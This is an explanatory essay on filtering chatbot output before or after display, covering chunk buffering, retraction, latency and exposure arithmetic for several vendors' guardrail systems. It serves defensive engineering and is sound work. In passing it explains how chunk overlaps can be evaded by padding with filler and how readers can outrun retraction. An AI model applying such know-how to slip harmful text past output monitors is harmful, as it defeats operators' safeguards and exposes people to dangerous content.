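# Filtering generated text before it is shown, or removing it afterwards

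## How an answer reaches the reader, and where a filter can act

Output filtering means checking the text a language model produces so that a service can withhold, cut short or remove whatever breaks its rules. Companies that run chatbots train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the training sometimes fails, so they generally use a separate program to inspect the model's answers, as Li, Sheng and colleagues describe in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025). Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, but the filter needs some of the text before it can judge the answer. The service can either hold the text until the filter reaches a verdict, which makes the reader wait, or display the text immediately and receive the verdict when the words are already on the screen.

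### How a model writes, and why products stream the result

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or a piece of a word. As a rule of thumb, a token is about four characters of English, and 100 tokens make about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka illustrates the process with the prompt "Every effort moves you". The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, in this case a comma, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text for the next token.

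The model generates tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it, so a 600-token answer takes 600 consecutive rounds. Generation ends when the model emits a special end-of-text token, the answer reaches a length limit, or the application around the model applies its own stopping rule. A filter can use such a rule to stop generation at token 300, in which case the second half of the answer is never generated.

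A service can collect all 600 tokens and send them together, or it can send each piece as it appears, which is streaming. OpenAI offers developers both. By default its interface returns the finished answer in one response; with streaming on, the opening of a joke arrives as a series of tiny messages holding "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust" and "atoms". In consumer chatbots streaming is the default for nearly every answer, according to Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*. They also measured how long complete replies take. Across 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from 2023 to 2025 the median was 6 seconds, and one reply in twenty took 43 seconds or more. Streaming leaves that total roughly where it was. What it shortens is the time to first token, the wait before anything appears, which OpenAI's *Latency optimization* puts at a second or less for a streamed answer. (Models that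 reason before answering first write tokens that the reader never sees, and the wait for those comes on top.)

Some evidence suggests that readers also prefer to see an answer appear gradually. Chen and colleagues studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer, which filled the screen in a fraction of a second, instead of streaming a new one. For 265 texts that visitors judged in both forms, the same words won 57% of decisive votes when streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters called the replayed version less complete and more superficial. Each doubling of the wait also lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 22%, with most of the drop in the slowest fifth of conversations.

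None of this involved a filter. If a service held an entire answer for checking and then released it all at once, readers would face a long wait followed by a sudden block of text, which compar:IA's visitors did not face together. The service could avoid the sudden block by releasing the checked text at a readable pace. The wait is harder to avoid, and it is the main reason product teams resist holding text back.

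Text can also appear on the screen well before the reader gets to it. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) cites an early experiment with computer displays in which people understood text better at 30 characters per second than at 15 or 960, though not better than at 120. At 30 characters per second, a 600-token answer (about 2,400 characters) would take 80 seconds to appear. Chatbots usually deliver an answer of that length much faster, so a reader may be several sentences behind the end of the text.

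### What an output filter is

Most output filters are classifiers, programs that take in a text and return a score for how likely it is to be harmful. OpenAI's moderation service is typical. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, including violence, self-harm and harassment, together with a yes-or-no flag. The operator of a product can set its own threshold and block any text that scores above it.

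A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that the filter blocks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes filters that flag "coke" when it means the drink, or "kill the lights". OpenAI warns that even a refusal can be flagged, since it often names the thing it refuses to help with. A false negative is harmful text that the filter lets through. For a given classifier, a lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, such as a reply to a nurse who has good reason to ask how much of a drug is an overdose. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

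Streaming makes the filter's task harder because it has to judge a prefix, the part of the answer written so far. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working recipe. They add two errors to the usual false positives and false negatives: flagging a prefix when the full answer would have been harmless, and flagging harmful text only after it has reached the reader. A test that only checks whether the filter caught a harmful answer misses the second error, because a filter that flags the last word scores the same as one that flags the first harmful sentence.

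### Why checking the request is not enough

Services do screen requests, which is simpler than also checking answers, but a harmless-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, someone asks an ordinary question about how toxic a pesticide is, and several paragraphs in, the answer turns into instructions for making it. A conversation can also escalate slowly without any single message looking wrong. The purpose of a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around a model's training, may become clear only once the model starts to answer. A model that reads web pages or documents may also take in instructions that a stranger, not the user, planted there.

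It is less clear how often an innocent request produces a harmful answer. Li and colleagues assembled a dataset with 12,837 harmful answers, and only 160 of them, about 1.2%, came from prompts without harmful intent. This figure can't serve as an estimate for real traffic, because the team built the collection from existing safety datasets and added answers from an "uncensored" model, one that does not refuse harmful requests as ordinary chatbots do. Still, it suggests that most of the harmful answers an output filter has to catch come from harmful requests that the check on the request missed. Harmful requests can also produce harmless answers, as about a third of the harmful prompts in the same dataset did (6,091 of 18,768).

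### From the model to the screen

Suppose a reader asks a harmless-looking question about pesticides, and the model writes an answer of 600 tokens, or about 450 words. The first 300 tokens are sound advice, but the rest explains how to make a poison. A service can act on this answer at four points.

1. The reader's app sends the question to the company's server. A filter can refuse it here, before the model starts. The service can also start the model at the same moment and cancel the answer if the question fails, a trick that OpenAI recommends to developers because it usually adds no delay. This question passes.
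2. The model writes, and its tokens arrive at the server one by one. The server can keep them in a buffer, a temporary store, until a filter has passed them. It may buffer the whole answer or work in chunks, blocks of consecutive tokens that the filter judges together. Text that fails here never leaves the server.
3. The server sends text to the reader's phone or browser. If it does so without waiting for the filter, the filter can work on a copy in the meantime, and a bad verdict can still stop the server from sending more.
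4. The text is on the screen. The server can now only instruct the app to delete it or cover it, and the app can obey only if its developers have written code for that.

A filter only returns a verdict, and the application chooses what to do with it, as Lenin and colleagues note of their own filter. The application may stop the stream, replace the rest of the answer with a safe ending, or let the answer finish and send it to a person for review.

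### Two questions that people run together

Output filtering involves two decisions, which are often merged into a single choice between blocking text before display and retracting it afterwards. The first is whether the check must finish before the reader receives the text (synchronous filtering) or may finish later (asynchronous filtering). The second is whether text already on the screen stays, disappears, or is replaced, for example by a notice or a safer answer, if the check flags it.

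Asynchronous filtering can leave inappropriate text on the reader's screen. In the asynchronous mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background. If it finds something inappropriate, it blocks later chunks but does not remove those already sent. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an asynchronous filter that also ends the stream late, and Microsoft advises developers to make their own applications remove the displayed text, which otherwise stays visible. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content may "briefly appear" when checks run in parallel, but the content will disappear only if someone has arranged for its removal.

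Even when text is checked before display, a product can still face the problem of what to do with text already shown. A filter that works in chunks may pass the first 200 tokens of the pesticide answer and block the next 200. The reader then sees a harmless fragment that breaks off, and the product must either leave it on screen or clear it.

A filter can stop an answer partway through whether it checks the text before or after the reader sees it. *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a toolkit whose filter reads chunks of 200 tokens by default. A single setting determines whether the reader receives each chunk before or after the check, and the answer ends if a chunk fails in either case. The table applies that chunk size to the pesticide answer, assuming the filter recognises the harm in the first chunk that contains any.

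| Arrangement | What reaches the reader | What is on the screen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer, then display it | Nothing | A notice |
| Check each chunk, then display it; stop at a bad one | 200 tokens, all harmless | The same 200 tokens, unless the app clears them |
| Display each chunk, then check it; stop at a bad one | 400 tokens, about 100 of them harmful | All 400 tokens |
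| The same, with retraction | 400 tokens, about 100 of them harmful | A notice, or nothing |
| Display everything, check at the end, retract | 600 tokens, about 300 of them harmful | A notice, or nothing |

Retraction changes the last column but not the middle one. In the two rows where the app retracts, the screen can end up looking the same as when the filter checks everything first, even though the reader has already been shown up to 300 harmful tokens.

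Real systems combine these elements. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier interrupts a streamed answer from a Claude model, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal" and the partial text remains in the response, so the developer has to decide what the reader sees next. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines stopping mid-answer with checking before display. A buffer releases only sentences that have passed the check, while the model writes the next one.

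### The three approaches

Three of the possible combinations have serious advocates. Pre-display filtering holds the pesticide answer, whole or in chunks, until the filter has passed it, so the reader has to wait but, if the filter works, never sees the poison instructions. Showing text at once and withdrawing it later gives the reader the answer, including the harmful half, as fast as the model can write it, and the system removes or replaces it only after a late verdict. Scoring text as it is written means judging each new token or sentence as it arrives and stopping the answer soon after token 300, so most of the harmful half is never generated.

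Scoring during writing overlaps with the other two, since the filter can stop an answer before or after its text is displayed. Unlike them, it requires the classifier to judge an unfinished answer. Li and colleagues call this partial detection and contrast it with full detection, in which the classifier waits for the complete text. With full detection, a service can handle a harmful answer only by delaying all of it, or by showing all of it and then trying to remove it.

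## The case for checking text before it is shown

Once a server has sent text to someone's phone, the company behind the chatbot no longer controls that copy. The user may already have read it, pasted it into a document or taken a screenshot. Frost (2026) points out in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that a filter cannot call back a forbidden passage if it detects the passage only after sending the last piece. If the filter finishes checking before the text is sent, whatever it blocks stays on the server, so nobody has to delete it from a screen or work out who saw it.

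Deleting a message from the chat window does not delete copies that people have already pasted elsewhere, and copying is common, at least when people use a chatbot for work. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for short writing and advice tasks, and 90% of them copied text at least once. The tasks invited copying and the text was harmless, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people would keep a dangerous answer.

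Checking text first also means the app doesn't need a way to remove it later. Microsoft recommends this approach to developers whose applications lack one, and gives customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries as an example. It also warns that copyrighted material flagged only after delivery may fall outside its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims. OpenAI also recommends checking first where compliance is critical.

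Checking text before it is shown keeps the reader from seeing harmful text while the classifier is still running, but only if the classifier catches it. If the classifier misses the poison instructions in the pesticide answer, the reader still sees them, just a few seconds later.

### Masking private details

A service can also edit text before showing it. Suppose a bank's chatbot writes a useful answer that includes another customer's name and phone number. Blocking the answer would withhold the useful part too. Amazon's filtering service, Bedrock Guardrails, has a mask mode that instead replaces each private detail with a tag such as "NAME-1", according to AWS.

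Masking depends on holding the text back. A phone number takes several tokens to write, and a filter may not recognise it until the last digits arrive. If the service has already sent the first digits, it can replace them with the tag only by changing what is on the screen, which is retraction. AWS does not support masking in Bedrock's asynchronous mode.

Some private details have a recognisable format, so a service may be able to catch them without holding the whole answer. *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, a proposal for the website-building system Drupal, suggests using one text pattern to start buffering and another to stop. This could work for an email address or a card number. But instructions for making a poison have no standard opening, so a filter that looks for them has to hold the whole answer.

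### Holding the whole answer

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes all 600 tokens into a buffer, the filter checks the complete answer, and the service sends either the answer or a notice. OpenAI's documentation and NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* explain that both companies' filtering toolkits work this way unless a developer turns streaming on.

A filter that checks the complete answer before it is shown needs to run only once and never has to classify an ambiguous partial answer.

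The disadvantage of checking text first is that readers wait longer to see it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports timings for 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the service returned complete answers, the first text appeared after 3.7 seconds on average and 7.4 seconds in the slowest case. With streaming on, the average was 0.5 seconds. But the streaming test used the setting that sends each chunk before checking it, so a service that checks first is unlikely to match that average.

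Waiting for the whole answer before showing it adds less delay when answers are short. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes software that lets researchers put a chatbot into an online study. Across several models and settings, the median wait for the first characters was 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without. The time the software took to display replies suggests that they were typically no longer than about 800 characters. For a chatbot that answers in a paragraph, holding the whole answer may therefore add only about a second, so a cautious service seems to have little reason to do anything more complicated.

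### Holding it chunk by chunk

The case for checking text in pieces is stronger for longer answers. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, does this by default. It collects text in a buffer, runs the filters, sends the text if it passes, and repeats until the answer ends. If a piece fails, the service returns an error instead. Amazon Bedrock's default synchronous mode also scans each piece before sending it.

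In NVIDIA's toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, a developer who wants text checked before it is shown has to switch off an option called stream_first, which is on by default. If the other settings stay at their defaults, NVIDIA says the sequence is as follows.

1. Tokens accumulate in the buffer until there are 200 of them. The setting for this number is chunk_size.
2. The filter reads the 200 tokens while the reader waits.
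3. If they pass, the reader receives them. If they fail, the toolkit sends an error message and ends the stream.
4. The toolkit keeps the last 50 tokens of the chunk and places them in front of the next 200. The setting for this overlap is context_size. The filter's second reading therefore covers tokens 151 to 400, but the reader receives only tokens 201 to 400.

The overlap is there for sentences that begin in one chunk and end in the next.

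Services choose very different chunk sizes. NVIDIA suggests 300 tokens with an overlap of 75 for what it calls maximum safety. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, Bedrock's agents (chatbots that can also carry out tasks) run the filter every 50 characters by default, or roughly every 12 tokens. The buffer that Yu and colleagues designed ends a chunk at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which averages about ten tokens. Cutting there gives the filter a complete phrase, although the rule makes no exception for decimal points or web addresses.

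### Harm that falls across a boundary

Two chunks that seem harmless separately can form a harmful answer. Suppose an answer names a common medicine at token 120 and gives the fatal quantity at token 210, without repeating the name. With NVIDIA's default settings, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200, which include the name but not the quantity. The second covers tokens 151 to 400, which include only the quantity. Both chunks may pass, and the reader would then see the medicine and its fatal quantity together.

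The 50-token overlap would have helped if the name had come at token 160. Larger chunks also help because they leave fewer boundaries for harmful text to cross. NVIDIA advises using chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that checks on 128-token chunks may miss violations that span two chunks.

A longer overlap reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Frost gives a short proof of this for filters that look for one phrase followed by another with any amount of text between them. However long the overlap is, the model can write the opening phrase, then enough filler to push it out of the overlap, then the closing phrase. Someone trying to get past the filter could ask the model to include the filler.

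One remedy is to reread the whole answer at every check, as Yu and colleagues' filter does. The filter would then check the quantity together with the name of the medicine. The reader would already have seen the name, but it is harmless without the quantity, which the service can still withhold. Rereading does mean processing more text. For a 600-token answer checked in chunks of 200, the filter processes 1,200 tokens, compared with 700 using the 50-token overlap. With chunks of 50, rereading raises the total to 3,900.

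Frost's remedy is to record how much of each forbidden pattern has matched so far, so the program never has to reread earlier text. In about 200,000 test cases, which cut texts into chunks in many different ways, it always made the same decision as a program that reread everything. It was also faster with small chunks, taking 30 milliseconds rather than 97 for a text of 16,384 characters in chunks of 64. With chunks of 512 characters, rereading was faster. The method works only for fixed patterns of words, so a paraphrase gets past it. Frost presents it as a backstop to a classifier that can judge meaning.

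Chunk boundaries can also cause false alarms. A program that searches for the whole word "color" will find a match if a chunk ends after those letters, even if the next chunk begins with "s" and the full word is "colors". Frost's program acts on the text received so far, so it can block an answer over a word that would not have been in the finished text. Rereading can't prevent this because the missing information comes later in the answer, and only a filter that waits for the end has all of it.

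### How long the reader waits

The wait for the first text is easy to work out. Let C be the number of tokens in a chunk, r the number of tokens the model writes per second, and d the time the filter takes to check a chunk. The model needs C/r seconds to fill the first chunk and the filter needs another d seconds to check it, so the first text appears after

C/r + d seconds.

Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes 0.3 seconds. If the service checks text in chunks of 200 tokens, the reader waits 200/50 + 0.3 = 4.3 seconds before seeing any text. If it holds a complete answer of 600 tokens, the wait is 600/50 + 0.3 = 12.3 seconds. These figures exclude the model's usual pause before its first token, which occurs with or without a filter.

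The timing of the later chunks depends on whether the model keeps writing during the checks. If it does, it finishes the second chunk at 8 seconds and the third at 12, and the filter clears them at 8.3 and 12.3. The reader waits 4.3 seconds for the answer to begin, but it ends only 0.3 seconds later than it would have without a filter.

This works as long as the filter can check a chunk in the time the model takes to write the next one. That requires d ≤ C/r, so a chunk must contain at least r × d tokens, or 15 in this example. With chunks of 10 tokens, the model fills one every 0.2 seconds but the filter takes 0.3 seconds to check it, so unchecked chunks queue up and the answer falls further and further behind. The table shows how chunk size affects a 600-token answer, assuming that the filter checks one chunk at a time.

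| Tokens per chunk | First text appears | Last text appears | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (whole answer) | 12.3 s | 12.3 s | 1 |
| 200 | 4.3 s | 12.3 s | 3 |
| 50 | 1.3 s | 12.3 s | 12 |
| 25 | 0.8 s | 12.3 s | 24 |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 18.2 s | 60 |

If the model pauses during each check, every check adds its full 0.3 seconds, and the answer in chunks of 50 ends at 15.6 seconds. Yu and colleagues compared pausing the model with letting it keep writing. They replayed recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with a filter that took 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing added 576 milliseconds in total. Letting the model keep writing added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, and about 100 milliseconds at 320.

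Checking smaller chunks lets the first text appear sooner, but the filter has less of the answer to work with and must run more often. Each run uses computing time and adds another chance of blocking a harmless answer by mistake. Yu and colleagues counted a harmless answer as wrongly flagged if their filter flagged it at any point. By that measure, the filter wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of harmless answers across five test sets, under a strict setting that treats "uncertain" as unsafe.

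The chunks can differ in size, although NVIDIA's toolkit has a single setting for all of them. Someone who reads four words a second needs more than half a minute for a 200-token chunk, and the next one arrives after four seconds, so only the first wait matters to that reader. A service could therefore start with a chunk of 25 tokens, follow it with chunks of 50 and 125, and clear them at 0.8, 1.8 and 4.3 seconds. The reader would still be on the first chunk when the third arrived. The filter would have little text to judge at the very start of the answer, but it would soon have as much as with 200-token chunks.

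### What the wait does to users

The main objection to checking text first is the delay, since a few seconds seems long in a product that normally responds in one. The closest test of this objection is an experiment by Tan and colleagues, which varied exactly the wait that the formula describes. The chatbot's first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at 25 tokens a second.

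The longer waits had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how frustrated they felt. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers slightly less thoughtful (5.8 out of 7) than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds (both 6.1), and slightly less useful than the 9-second group did. About a quarter of the 2-second group noticed a delay, compared with two thirds at 9 seconds and four fifths at 20. Of the 140 people who noticed one, 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, 14% suspected a technical fault, and 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

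A wait of 4.3 seconds falls between the two shorter delays in the experiment, so on this evidence it should not make an answer seem worse. But the participants were paid to finish three tasks, and each experienced only one delay. Unlike real users, they had no faster chatbot to compare it with and no reason to leave.

Evidence from real users is less favourable to checking text first, though it measures something else. On compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found that most of the loss of follow-up questions occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations. In the faster half of that fifth, the typical wait was 55 seconds, and people were 0.9 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question than in the fastest tenth of conversations. In the slower half, the typical wait was 111 seconds and the drop was 3.6 points. Where typical waits were 10 to 40 seconds, the difference was less than half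 a point.

Logs of everyday ChatGPT use showed a different pattern. Replies there were much quicker, and most of the loss came early. On average, 39% of replies led to another message. The rate was 1.4 points lower for the second-fastest tenth of replies than for the fastest tenth, and even for the slowest tenth it was only 2.2 points lower. So even a short delay may cost some follow-up questions. (People also stop because they have what they came for, as Chen and colleagues point out.)

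Both sets of figures measure the time until the answer is complete. Holding text in chunks barely changes that time if the filter keeps up with generation. In the example above, it rises from 12 seconds to 12.3. The field data therefore don't show what happens when the first word is four seconds late but the answer still finishes on time. The laboratory experiment tested a late first word, but on people who could not easily leave. How much harm a 4.3-second wait does in an ordinary product remains uncertain, and the evidence gives no reason to think it is large.

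There is better evidence against showing a long answer all at once. Visitors to compar:IA were less likely to vote for an answer that appeared instantly. The penalty looked larger for long answers, at 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged over 1,500, but a separate test for a trend with length was inconclusive. Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still being written. From a base of 5.6%, an answer's thumbs-up rate fell 3.0 points when it appeared instantly beside a streamed answer, but only 1.4 points when both answers appeared instantly. An ordinary chatbot shows one answer at a time, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how its users would react.

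Showing text in chunks is a milder version of the same thing. Chen and colleagues cite Jin and Gong (2026), who found that people accept AI answers more readily when the text appears word by word than line by line. The difference shrank when people needed to understand the content. I expect a 200-token block to feel more abrupt than a line, but neither study tested one.

Developers notice the bursts. In a 2024 forum thread titled *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, one reported a stall that other users traced to Azure's default buffering. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, describes Azure's output as slow and "in big chunks". One fix it lists is switching to Azure's asynchronous filter, which makes the stream smoother but no longer checks text before it is shown.

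### Smoothing the display and speeding up the filter

The same help page describes a fix that keeps the check. A function called smoothStream takes each chunk as it arrives and passes it on one word at a time. If the service releases a 200-token chunk at 50 tokens a second, the chunk takes four seconds to appear, just long enough for the filter to clear the next one. The reader then sees a steady stream that runs 4.3 seconds behind the model.

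A service can pace a complete answer in the same way. Simple Chat reveals every reply at 20 milliseconds per character, even when the whole reply has already arrived. compar:IA was designed to pace its stored answers by splitting them into about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them, but a software fault cut the pauses short. It is not yet known whether pacing would remove the penalty that Chen and colleagues found, and they suggest testing a readable pace.

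Pacing also has a safety benefit. Suppose the server releases text at 25 tokens a second, half the speed at which the model writes. When the second chunk of the pesticide answer fails at 8.3 seconds, the reader has seen only 100 of the 200 tokens that passed. The server can drop the other 100 and end the answer at a sensible place instead of where the chunk stopped.

Smoothing does not shorten the wait for the first text, but a faster filter can if the chunks are also smaller. The filters timed in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. With 200-token chunks, replacing a 0.3-second check with one of these would cut the first wait from 4.3 seconds to about 4.0, because the model spends nearly all of that time filling the chunk. Few readers would notice the difference. A faster filter helps more by letting the service use much smaller chunks without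 falling behind. At 50 tokens a second, a 0.3-second check needs chunks of at least 15 tokens to keep pace, while Yu and colleagues' 36-millisecond check needs only two. With their ten-token chunks, the first text would appear after about a quarter of a second.

Faster models also shorten the wait. At 200 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk can be shown after 1.3 seconds even with the slow check, although the minimum chunk size for the check to keep pace with generation rises to 60 tokens.

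With a fast filter and small chunks, a service can check every word before displaying it and still respond almost at once. Small chunks make the classifier's task harder, because it has to decide, ten tokens at a time, whether an unfinished answer is safe to release.

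## The case for showing text at once and withdrawing it later

In an ordinary product nearly every answer is harmless, so a service that checks text before showing it makes all its readers wait to protect a few. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful. With the 200-token chunks and 0.3-second checks of the earlier example, every reader waits 4.3 seconds for the first words, so readers wait a total of about 72 minutes for the filter to stop one harmful answer. A service that shows text at once avoids that wait, but one reader in 1,000 sees some harmful text before the service removes it.

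Whether the wait is justified depends on how harmful the stopped answer would have been. Taking 72 minutes of other people's time seems excessive to stop a crude joke in a tool for comedy writers, but it is easily justified to stop a working recipe for a poison. The wait per harmful answer stopped also shrinks as harmful answers become more common. In a product where one answer in 20 is harmful, it is only 86 seconds in total across all readers.

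### Using a slower checker

Showing text first also lets a service use a checker that would be too slow to run before the text is shown. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one such checker, a language model that is given a written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a verdict. An ordinary classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy, so the company has to retrain it when the rules change. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and in some launches has used as much as 16% of its total computing power on this sort of reasoning.

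If such a check takes three seconds, a service that holds back a complete 600-token answer makes the reader wait 15 seconds, while showing the answer at once adds no delay. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously so that users get a fast response and the company can still step in.

A slower checker isn't always better. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform the slower gpt-oss-safeguard. A service can also use a slow checker without showing every answer before it has been checked. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over the text and sends only what they flag to the slower Safety Reasoner. A service could hold back only the flagged answers, so other users would wait only for the fast check.

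### Judging the whole answer

A filter that waits for the end of an answer has context that a filter working in chunks lacks. Suppose an answer about medical myths opens by describing a "cure" that involves drinking bleach, and explains two paragraphs later that drinking bleach can kill. A filter that checked only the opening might block the answer, but one that checked the whole answer would be much more likely to recognise it as a warning.

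The company Portkey makes a gateway, which is software that passes requests between an app and a model. The gateway forwards each piece of a streamed answer as it arrives, runs the filter on the full text after the last piece, and then sends an extra message with the verdict. Portkey describes these verdicts as "informational only", so the app's developers have to decide whether to hide an answer that fails, request another, or just log the verdict.

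By then the reader has the entire answer. A service that held the answer until the end would give its filter the same context and show none of the harmful text. The need for context is therefore a good reason to prefer checking the answer after it is shown over checking it in chunks, but not over checking the complete answer before showing it. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes another gateway that offers both options. By default, the gateway withholds the answer until it passes a scan, then releases it all at once. For chatbots and coding tools that need to be fast, a developer can show the text as it is generated and use the scan as an audit.

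### Azure's Asynchronous Filter

Microsoft's documentation shows in detail what a late verdict looks like to an app. When a developer selects the Asynchronous Filter, Azure OpenAI sends each token as the model writes it, with no buffer. The filter runs alongside, and its results arrive in the same stream as separate messages, which Microsoft calls annotations. An annotation adds no text to the answer. It gives ratings for categories such as hate and violence, along with three numbers that tie the ratings to text the app already has:

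- start_offset is the character position where the rated text begins.
- end_offset is the position where it ends.
- check_offset is the position up to which the filter has completely finished. It never goes down.

All three count from the start of the prompt, not the start of the answer.

In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks "What is color?" The first annotation rates characters 44 to 198 as safe. The last rates characters 44 to 571 and arrives after the message that marks the end of the model's answer. An app can therefore show the complete answer before the filter's ratings are complete. The last check_offset is only 506, although the rated text runs to 571, so an app that waited for check_offset to reach the end would never treat this answer as cleared. The app must also watch for the end of the stream.

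If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter's signal will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. This limits the delay, but it doesn't help with violations that the filter misses.

### What happens to a song lyric

Microsoft also documents the stream produced by a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The filter blocks the lyrics as protected material, which means known text such as lyrics or articles.

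1. An annotation rates the request itself as safe.
2. The tokens arrive one by one: "Hey", "Jude", a comma, and so on. The app displays them.
3. An annotation rates characters 65 to 1056 as safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Its check_offset is still 65.
4. A second message covers the same characters. It reports protected material and gives "content_filter" as the reason for ending the answer.
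5. The stream closes.

The flagged range is 991 characters long, almost the full 1,000, and seems to begin at the first word of the answer. It starts at position 65, which is about 30 more than the length of the request. The "What is color?" example has the same gap, probably because the service adds some formatting around the request.

The message in step 3 could easily mislead a developer because it contains four "safe" ratings, even though the filter had not finished checking any part of the answer. The unchanged check_offset shows this. An app that treated those ratings as final would be wrong one message later.

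After step 5, the lyrics are still on the screen. The app has to check why the stream ended, match the flagged range to the text it has displayed, and delete or cover that text. It can't remove just one verse, because the flagged range covers everything from the first line onward.

The app should also confirm that the filter ran. If the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the service completes the request without filtering and reports an error in the response, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. In asynchronous mode, an app that ignored the error could keep waiting for a result on text the filter never checked.

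### How much of it the reader has read

If an app removes text as soon as the model has written a thousand characters, the reader won't have read most of it. A thousand characters is about 250 tokens, or 190 words. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces that in five seconds. Someone who reads four words a second will have read about 20 words by then, and would need about 47 seconds to read them all.

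Retraction looks even better when the harm comes late in an answer. In the pesticide answer, the poison instructions begin after token 300, six seconds in. If the signal comes 1,000 characters later, it arrives at 11 seconds. By then the reader has read about 44 words and has some 180 harmless ones left before the instructions, so the app can remove the instructions before the reader reaches them.

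This depends on the reader starting at the top and reading steadily. But people skim, and someone who wanted the instructions could scroll straight to them, or save the stream with a program that ignores the delete command. Such people may be a large part of the audience for harmful answers, since nearly all the harmful answers Li and colleagues collected came from prompts with harmful intent.

Pacing the display also helps here. If the service released text at reading speed, about five tokens a second, while the filter worked ahead, the reader would receive about 27 unchecked tokens in five seconds instead of 250. But people who skim would find the display slow until the filter caught up.

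### Bedrock and NeMo Guardrails

Like Azure's asynchronous mode, Amazon Bedrock's stops sending text once its scan finds something inappropriate. Microsoft limits how late this can happen to 1,000 characters, but AWS sets no such limit. Bedrock's mode also cannot mask private details, so the other customer's phone number in the bank chatbot's answer could reach the reader.

NVIDIA gives two different accounts of how NeMo Guardrails works when stream_first is on. According to its documentation, the toolkit collects 200 tokens, sends them to the reader, checks them, and moves on to the next chunk only if they pass. If the filter catches the first harmful chunk, the reader sees at most 200 harmful tokens. According to NVIDIA's developer blog, tokens go out as the model writes them, and the check starts once 200 have accumulated.

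NVIDIA's timings fit the blog's account better. The model would have had to generate more than 360 tokens a second to fill a 200-token buffer in the 0.55 seconds that NVIDIA measured with stream_first on. In both accounts, the reader keeps any text the toolkit has already sent, and NVIDIA leaves the app's developer to deal with it.

The systems also differ in what a developer gets by simply turning streaming on.

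| System | With streaming on and nothing else changed | To get the other order |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Checks first | Select the Asynchronous Filter |
| Amazon Bedrock | Checks first | Set the processing mode to asynchronous |
| NeMo Guardrails | Shows first | Turn stream_first off |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Shows first | Turn streaming off |

Streaming is off by default in both NeMo Guardrails and the OpenAI library. A developer who turns it on in either, perhaps only to make a chatbot feel quicker, also lets readers see unchecked text. On Azure and Bedrock, developers decide separately whether to show unchecked text.

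### The price of each second saved

The most harmful text a reader can see before the filter reacts follows from the same three quantities as the delay: C tokens in a chunk, r tokens written per second, and d seconds per check. Suppose the service keeps sending text during the check, and the harm begins with the first token of a chunk. The reader receives all C tokens before the check starts, and another r × d while it runs. The exposure is therefore at most

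C + r·d tokens.

If the system checks text in chunks of 200 tokens, generates 50 tokens a second and takes 0.3 seconds for each check, a reader can see up to 215 harmful tokens, or about 160 words, before the text is withdrawn. That total includes the 200 tokens in the chunk and the 15 generated during the check. If the harm begins with the last token of a chunk, the reader sees only 16 harmful tokens. In the pesticide answer, it begins halfway through the second chunk, so the reader sees 115.

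These figures assume that the filter checks text as fast as the model generates it and recognises the harm in the first chunk that contains any. If a chunk ends with 20 harmful tokens and that is too few for the filter to recognise, it won't react until it has checked the next chunk, and the exposure rises to 235 tokens.

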